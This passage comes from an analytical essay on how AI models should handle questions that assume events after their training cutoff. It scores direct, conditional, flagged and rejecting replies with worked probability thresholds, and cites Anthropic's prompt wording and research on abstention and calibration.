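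That rule clearly bars a model from rejecting the tenant's premise. Whether it also bars a direct answer depends on what counts as confirming. "No, you don't have to pay the increase yet" doesn't state that the act exists, but by Kaplan's reasoning it implicitly confirms it. However, Anthropic wrote the rule for "claims", and the tenant's question only assumes the claim, so a model that follows the rule when users announce news could still overlook it when they take the news for granted.

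None of the instructions mentions a conditional answer. They permit one, but Claude could follow them all by replying that it can't confirm the act and that the tenant should turn on search. That reply is honest, but it omits the more useful conditional answer, which Claude could work out from the 90 days in the question.

Other parts of the prompt make a better reply more likely. Anthropic asks Claude to keep disclaimers brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. For legal questions, Claude should give the facts a person needs to decide, rather than a confident recommendation, and note that it isn't a lawyer. A reply that follows these instructions might read: "I can't confirm the Rent Notice Act, which may be newer than my information. If it is in force and requires 90 days' notice, six weeks is too short. I'm not a lawyer, so you may want to check the act's text and effective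 date, or you can turn on web search and I'll look it up."

The instruction about current facts could make this reply worse. It works well when someone asks what the notice period is, because an old answer with a warning is better than none. But the tenant has just reported a change. If Claude followed the instruction here, it might begin with the 30-day rule and add that the rule could be outdated, which the tenant could easily mistake for a denial of the change.

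The instructions on mental health create another risk. Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs of a user who seems to be losing touch with reality. Someone who insists that US forces have seized a foreign president may look like such a user to a model with no record of the event. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. That helps, but the model must still decide whether a disagreement about unfamiliar news is reasonable.

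### Instructions and behavior

A published instruction is evidence of what a company wants its model to do, but not of what the model actually does. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models could repeat the year given in a system prompt and still write as if that year were in the future. The *HALLMARK* test is more encouraging, since models labeled fewer recent papers as fabricated after a reminder of their cutoffs. Neither study tested Anthropic's wording.

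The Maduro question doesn't settle the matter either. Claude answered Wired's question correctly, and Anthropic had already told it, in the latest prompts it had published by then, to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about later events. But a model that relied on that rule alone would have declined to confirm the event. Claude probably answered correctly because it searched, in which case its success came from the search tool and the instructions for using it.

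Worked examples might make the rule more effective. The Fable 5.1 prompt illustrates its copyright rules with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a blue hedgehog, and gives a sample reply that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it replied in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. This was one trial with a request copied from the prompt, so it doesn't show how well the example works for other characters. The prompt's paragraph on later events has no example, while *LLMpedia*'s instructions include three to teach a model that missing evidence is not a contradiction. An example in which a user asks about an unfamiliar law and Claude replies with a flag and a conditional answer would show the model that the rule also covers premises.

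Researchers could measure the paragraph's effect fairly easily, because Anthropic doesn't apply these prompts when other companies' software uses Claude through its programming interface (API). They could use the API to ask paired questions about real and invented later events, with and without the paragraph, and count how often each of the four replies appears. If the paragraph works, direct answers and rejections should both become rarer for real and invented events.

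The same gap affects ordinary users. A tenants' association that builds an advice service on Claude through the API doesn't get this wording automatically. If it doesn't supply the date, the cutoff and a rule for later events, the model will use its default behavior when tenants ask about those events.

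## Choosing between a direct answer, a conditional answer, a flag and a rejection

A model that can search should usually do so before it chooses a reply. If it can't search, or if the search is inconclusive, it has to choose based on what it already knows. The choice depends mainly on what the premise conflicts with and how likely the premise is to be true.

### What the premise conflicts with

A premise can look false to a model for four reasons:

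| The premise conflicts with | Example | Could a later event make it true? | Can a model reject it from memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary truth | Mathematicians have found pi to be rational | No | Yes |
| A settled past record | France won the men's football World Cup in 2022 | No | Yes, if the training data covers the record well |
| A fact that can change | Zohran Mamdani is mayor of New York | Yes | No |
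| Nothing the model knows | Port Ellery postponed its lantern parade | Yes | No |

A model can sometimes know that a premise is false whatever the date. Johann Lambert proved in the 18th century that pi is not a ratio of two whole numbers, so nobody can have found in September 2026 that it is one. Argentina beat France in the 2022 World Cup final, and no later match can change that. But a model can't rule out a new mayor just because the name isn't on its old list, or rule out a claim about Port Ellery just because it has no information about it.

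Some facts, such as whether a person is alive, can change in only one direction. A model that knows Dick Cheney died in November 2025 can reject the premise that he gave a speech the following spring, but a model whose training data describes him as living can't reject the premise that he has died.

Official records can also change. A model trained in 2011 would have learned that Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times. In 2012, cycling's governing body took away all seven titles, which changed the official list of winners but not the order in which the riders had finished. A model should also distinguish a finding from an announcement of it. "Why did a professor announce that pi is rational?" may have a true premise, because people sometimes announce false results.

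### A premise that was false until November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis shows how easy it is to put a premise in the wrong row. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and for more than 160 years nobody could prove it. Suppose someone asks a model, "Now that there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, what follows from it?"

For most of that time, the question had a false premise, and people who assumed otherwise were quickly corrected. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) told a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that an expert committee in India had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Fifteen minutes later, another member replied that the error in the proof was well known. A model trained on such exchanges has good reason to treat anyone who mentions a proof as mistaken.

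On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

The hypothesis itself is a necessary truth, like the irrationality of pi. But "nobody has proved it" is a fact about mathematicians, and it can go out of date just as "Eric Adams is mayor of New York" can. A model that treats everything about mathematics as timeless will confidently reject the new proof.

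After the announcement of a claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best reply for a model with search changed over a weekend. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), published on the Friday of the announcement, had the subtitle "Huge news, if true" and described what would follow if the argument survived scrutiny. A conditional answer like this was right that day. By Monday, the headline of The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) supported a direct answer. A model without search whose data ends in June 2026 can't make that change, so it should still use a flag or a conditional answer in December.

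### Scoring the four replies

When a model can't tell whether a premise is true, the choice of reply depends on *p*, the probability that it is. The calculation below takes *p* as given and scores each reply by how much it helps or harms the user. The scores are invented, but their order follows from the two errors described earlier.

| Reply | Score if the premise is true | Score if it is false |
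|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | −2 |
| Conditional answer | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Flag alone | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rejection | −2 | 1 |

Direct answers and rejections are the most useful replies when they are right and the most harmful when they are wrong. A conditional answer is a little less useful than a correct direct answer because the user still has to check the premise. If the premise is false, the conditional answer wastes some of the user's time, and a careless reader may miss the "if". A flag does little more than give the user a reason to check the premise, which is slightly more valuable when the premise is false.

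A reply's average score is *p* times its score if the premise is true, plus (1 − *p*) times its score if it is false:

Direct answer: *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

Conditional answer: 0.7*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p* − 0.2

Flag: 0.2*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 − 0.1*p*

Rejection: −2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*

The best reply changes where two of these lines cross. Rejection and a flag are equally good when 1 − 3*p* = 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.7/2.9, or about 0.24. A flag and a conditional answer are equally good at *p* = 0.50, and a conditional answer and a direct answer are equally good at *p* = 1.8/2.1, or about 0.86.

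| Probability that the premise is true | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Below 24% | Rejection |
| 24% to 50% | Flag |
| 50% to 86% | Conditional answer |
| Above 86% | Direct answer |

In the earlier example, the tenant's question raised the probability of the Rent Notice Act having passed to about 69%. At that probability, a conditional answer scores 0.42 on average, a flag 0.23, a direct answer 0.07 and a rejection −1.07. A flag was never the single best choice on the benchmark's 1-to-5 scale, but here it is the best choice over a range of probabilities because a wrong verdict loses more points than a right one gains.

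The bands depend on the stakes. Suppose a false rejection carries a penalty of only 0.5, perhaps because the user asked about a football coach and will look up the name anyway. The average score of a rejection is then 1 − 1.5*p*, which equals the average score of a flag at *p* = 0.50. A conditional answer also becomes as good as a flag at that point, so there is no longer a band where a flag alone is best. The model should reject the premise below 50% and answer conditionally just above it.

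The model needs to be more confident in the premise before answering directly when a false acceptance would do more harm. If a direct answer could get the tenant evicted, and so scores −10 when the premise is false, the model should keep its answer conditional until *p* reaches 97%.

The table leaves out a flag followed by a conditional answer. Suppose this combination scores 0.65 if the premise is true, because it is slightly longer, and 0.1 if the premise is false, because the flag makes the user more likely to check. It would then be the best reply when the probability that the premise is true is between 31% and 86%, replacing the conditional answer alone throughout its range and the flag alone in much of its range.

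### When a low probability is not enough

The bands conflict with the sorting when a premise is unlikely but nothing rules it out. By June 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years. A model that assumed one proof every 167 years would estimate a 0.3% chance of a proof in the following six months. If people were 20 times as likely to mention a proof when one existed as when none did, a question that mentioned one would raise the estimate to about 6%. A model that followed the bands would then wrongly reject the premise.

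The 6% estimate was probably a bad one, although a single unlikely event doesn't prove that. Williams mentions that OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, that September, so the historical rate no longer applied. A model with a June cutoff couldn't have known this.

Models are also poor at estimating *p*. When Wagner asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B whether the premises of Reddit questions were sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise. Those averages are on either side of the 0.86 boundary, but they are so close that many questions would fall in the wrong band. For recent events, models often underestimate *p* instead. GPT-5.1, for example, called most genuine recent papers fabricated.

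A model should therefore sort premises first and reject from memory only those in the first two rows of the sorting table. For any other premise in the lowest band, it should use a flag that admits doubt. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this rule would lower its average score, because at 6% a rejection averages 0.82 points and a flag 0.29. The rule raises the score if more than 24% of the premises that the model rates this unlikely turn out to be true. After a thorough search, a low *p* rests on evidence about the period in question, so a rejection is justified again.

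### Older rules for declining to answer

The flag in this model is an old idea. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify something. Engineers call this the *reject option*, which is a confusing name here because withholding a verdict corresponds to a flag, not a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the best strategy is to decline when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from declining. For example, if a machine that reads postcodes loses 1 point for each error and 0.1 points for each envelope it passes to a person, it should guess only when it is more than 90% sure.

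Chow's kind of choice would let a model only answer directly, flag or reject. Under the scores above, it would reject below 24%, flag from 24% to 74% and answer directly above 74%. Adding the conditional answer replaces the flag from 50% to 74% and the direct answer from 74% to 86%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to tests of language models. Most such tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *q* is the chance that an answer is correct, answering is worthwhile when

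*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The penalties for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% are 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.)

A wrong direct answer to the tenant loses 2 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of two-thirds. The threshold in the model above is higher, at 86%, because the alternative to a direct answer is a conditional answer worth well over 0 points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, because a model can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question.

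Their paper also describes an ideal that fits conditional answers well, in which a model gives the most useful reply that it has at least *t* confidence in. The model may be only 69% sure that the tenant can refuse the increase, but nearly certain that six weeks is too short *if* the act is in force and requires 90 days' notice. The conditional answer would therefore meet a 90% threshold and still be useful to the tenant.

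The right threshold depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity. They also note that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. A developer who wants to apply bands like those above therefore has to choose them.

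Models don't seem to follow such thresholds naturally. In 1,000 trials described in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B generally declined to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That figure is for confidence in an answer rather than in a premise, but a model with a similar threshold for premises would give far too many direct answers.

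Telling a model the scores may not help either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When it also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on whether the models declined.

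These models are small. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and according to Moon, all four declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they would have scored better by declining every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method intended to teach models to adapt to a stated threshold, which an earlier method had failed to do.

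Moon's results suggest that naming a type of reply affects a model more than describing how that reply is rewarded. A developer who wants more conditional answers should probably ask for them and give examples. But the model could then answer every question conditionally, just as Moon's models abstained on almost every question, so the developer also has to check that it still gives direct answers.

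A program outside the model could apply the thresholds instead. Moon tried this by converting each model's rating of its own answer into a probability. It worked fairly well when Moon based the conversion on the test questions themselves. When Moon based it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" instruction. A program for post-cutoff premises would therefore need to be calibrated on questions about recent events.

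### One question, four replies

Each of the four replies to the tenant's question is right given certain evidence. The probabilities for the last three rows come from the earlier examples.

| What the model has to go on | *p* | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the act, on the legislature's website | 99% | "No, not yet. The Rent Notice Act took effect on October 1 and requires 90 days' notice, but your landlord gave you six weeks. Keep paying your current rent, and tell your landlord in writing that the notice is too short." |
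| Only the tenant's question | 69% | "If the Rent Notice Act is in force and requires 90 days' notice, six weeks is too short and you don't have to pay the increase yet. Check the act's effective date before you refuse to pay." |
| A web search that found nothing | 31% | "I searched the web and found no Rent Notice Act, but a search can miss recent state laws, so I can't tell you whether it passed. The legislature's website should list every new act, and you have six weeks to check." |
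| The state's complete register of new laws, with no such act | 2% | "The state's register of new laws has no Rent Notice Act and shows no change to the 30-day rule. Six weeks' notice is enough, so the increase is due on the date your landlord gave." |

The rejection tells the tenant where the model looked and, unlike ChatGPT's denials, doesn't guess how the tenant came to believe in the act.

When a model without search flags a question, the reason it gives should depend on the supposed date of the event. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for writing training examples for a model with a fictional cutoff of December 2035. For an invented event dated 2030 to 2035, the preferred reply is that the model has no record of it. If the event is dated 2036 or later, the preferred reply is that it comes after the cutoff and the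 model can't answer.

That distinction is sound, but the second reply needs two changes before it suits the tenant. "This happened after my cutoff" implies that the event happened, so "this would be after my cutoff" is better. The model also shouldn't conclude that it can't answer when it can still give a conditional answer.

### When part of the premise is wrong

The tenant assumes that the act passed, that it is in force, and that it requires 90 days' notice. The legislature may have passed the act but changed the notice period to 60 days. A model that found the 60-day version could mistakenly reject the whole premise, when the tenant is wrong only about the length of the notice period. That error doesn't affect the answer, because six weeks is 42 days, which is too short either way.

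A conditional answer can allow for such mistakes by using the weakest condition that supports the conclusion. The tenant doesn't need the act to require exactly 90 days' notice, so the model can write, "If the act is in force and requires more than six weeks' notice, you don't have to pay the increase yet." Suppose there is a 69% chance that the act is in force and, if it is, an 80% chance that it requires 90 days and a 95% chance that it requires more than six weeks. The 90-day condition then has a 55% chance of being true, and the six-week condition has a 66% chance.

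*WorldReasoner* (2026), which tests AI forecasters, gives its annotators separate fact-checking labels for an event that didn't happen as described, a real event with the wrong date, and an event that public sources can neither confirm nor refute. A model answering a question that assumes several things at once needs to distinguish at least these three cases. If only the date is wrong, for example, it should say "The act passed in August, not September" rather than "There is no such act."

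The parts of a question can also fall into different rows of the sorting table. If a user asks why a governor who died in 2020 signed the Rent Notice Act in 2026, the model can reject the claim about who signed the act and flag the act itself: "That governor died in 2020, so somebody else must have signed the act if it passed. I can't confirm that it did."

When a question assumes several uncertain claims, the chance that all of them are true can be much lower than the chance of any one. The earlier question of why Governor Ortiz stopped opposing the act after the senate passed it in September assumes both a vote and a change of mind. If there is an 80% chance that the vote happened, and a 50% chance of the change of mind given the vote, the chance of both is only 40%. A useful flag separates what the model knows from what it doesn't: "Ortiz opposed the bill in March. I can't confirm the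 September vote or any change of position since then."

### Answers that hold either way

Sometimes the model can answer without knowing whether the premise is true. Suppose the landlord had given only ten days' notice. The model can reply, "No, ten days is too short under the 30-day rule I know of, and it would also be too short under a 90-day rule." This answer would be wrong only if the state had cut the notice period to ten days or less.

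If such a reply scores 0.9 in both cases, it beats a direct answer unless *p* is above 97%, and it beats a rejection unless *p* is below 3%. A model should therefore look for such a reply before it tries to estimate *p*.

With six weeks' notice, the two rules lead to opposite answers, but some advice holds under both. The tenant owes the current rent, the increase can't be due for another six weeks, and there is time to read the act before then. A model could start with this advice and then give the conditional answer.

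### When "if" does not prevent invention

A conditional answer works for the tenant because the conclusion follows from the information in the question. The question of why Port Ellery postponed its lantern parade contains no information about the reason. The answer "If the town postponed it, the reason was a forecast of strong winds" would still invent a reason, because the "if" covers only whether the postponement happened.

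The scores for this question are therefore different. If an invented reason makes a conditional answer worth −0.5 when the premise is true and −1 when it is false, that answer scores worse than a flag at every value of *p*. A direct answer has the same problem. Even if the user proves that the town postponed the parade, the model still has no information about the reason, and its answer should make that clear.

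So the model has to judge both whether the premise is likely enough and whether it could answer if the premise were true. Wagner found some support for judging similar questions separately. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered only if the question passed a threshold for being answerable and the answer passed another for being likely to be correct. It kept 75% of its correct answers while meeting preset limits on both kinds of error. With a single confidence threshold, it kept 31%. The test included only 16 questions that the model could answer correctly, so the exact figures mean little.

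Many questions fall between the tenant's and the one about Port Ellery. Training data that ends in August 2025 includes nothing about why María Corina Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, but it does cover her leadership of Venezuela's democracy movement. A model trained on it could reply, "I can't confirm the award because my training data ends before then. If she won, the most likely reason is her work for democracy in Venezuela, but I haven't seen the committee's explanation." That guess would have been right. The *Parallel Universes* instructions similarly allow a vague hypothesis about invented events before the cutoff, if the model clearly labels it as one.

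A model can also safely mention plans announced before its cutoff. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) includes rules for judging what a model may say as of a given date. Under these rules, the model may say that organizers had scheduled or announced an event, but not that the event took place or who won. If the training data mentions a senate vote planned for September, the model can tell the tenant about the plan, which makes the act more plausible without confirming it.

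Requests for finished text are riskier. When asked for a press release about the act's new rules on deposits, a model might write "if" in the first sentence and then make up the rules, but people could easily forward the release without that sentence. The model could instead leave blanks for the details and ask the user to fill them in.

### Objections

A conditional answer repeats the premise, which readers may remember without the "if". The risk is greatest when the premise harms somebody. "If Governor Ortiz took the bribe, the state can remove her from office" spreads an accusation, even though the sentence is true. If the scoring takes 1.5 points from a conditional answer to such a question when the premise is false, a flag is better until *p* reaches 78%. For harmless premises, the model can put the condition first and add a flag, so that a reader who skims is less likely to miss the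 condition. An experiment would have to measure how often readers drop the "if", and the −0.2 in the scoring table is only a guess at the harm this does.

Flags have the opposite problem, because people who see them constantly will stop reading them. If this habit lowers a flag's score from 0.2 to −0.1 when the premise is true, its band shrinks from 24%–50% to 27%–38%. That is a good reason to flag less often, but not to replace flags with confident guesses.

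A model can reserve flags for questions whose answers depend on the premise. If someone wants a quick soup recipe because a rally for the Rent Notice Act ran late, the model can give the recipe without mentioning its training cutoff.

The third objection is that rules like Anthropic's instruction to neither confirm nor deny later events, if applied literally, treat an absurd claim like an ordinary one. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that this would be too cautious. GPT-4o-mini cited general knowledge as its basis for judging about half of their 240 false claims. Their example of such knowledge is that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips, which gives a model reason to doubt a claim that it has started, even without this month's news.

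The sorting handles many of these cases because a claim about a new event often depends on something older, such as a law of physics or the date of a person's death, and the model can reject that part from memory. But the model needs an actual conflict with what it knows, not just a feeling that the claim sounds absurd. For nine of the 240 claims, GPT-4o-mini's stated basis was that they resembled known conspiracy theories. All nine were false, but a true report that US forces had seized a foreign president and flown him out of the country might also have resembled a conspiracy theory.

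When a claim is surprising but possible, the model can include its doubt in the flag. If a user asks why the United States captured Maduro, a model without search could reply, "I have no record of this, and it would be very unusual, but it could have happened after my training cutoff. You can check a current news site." This reply would have been accurate both the day before the capture and the day after.
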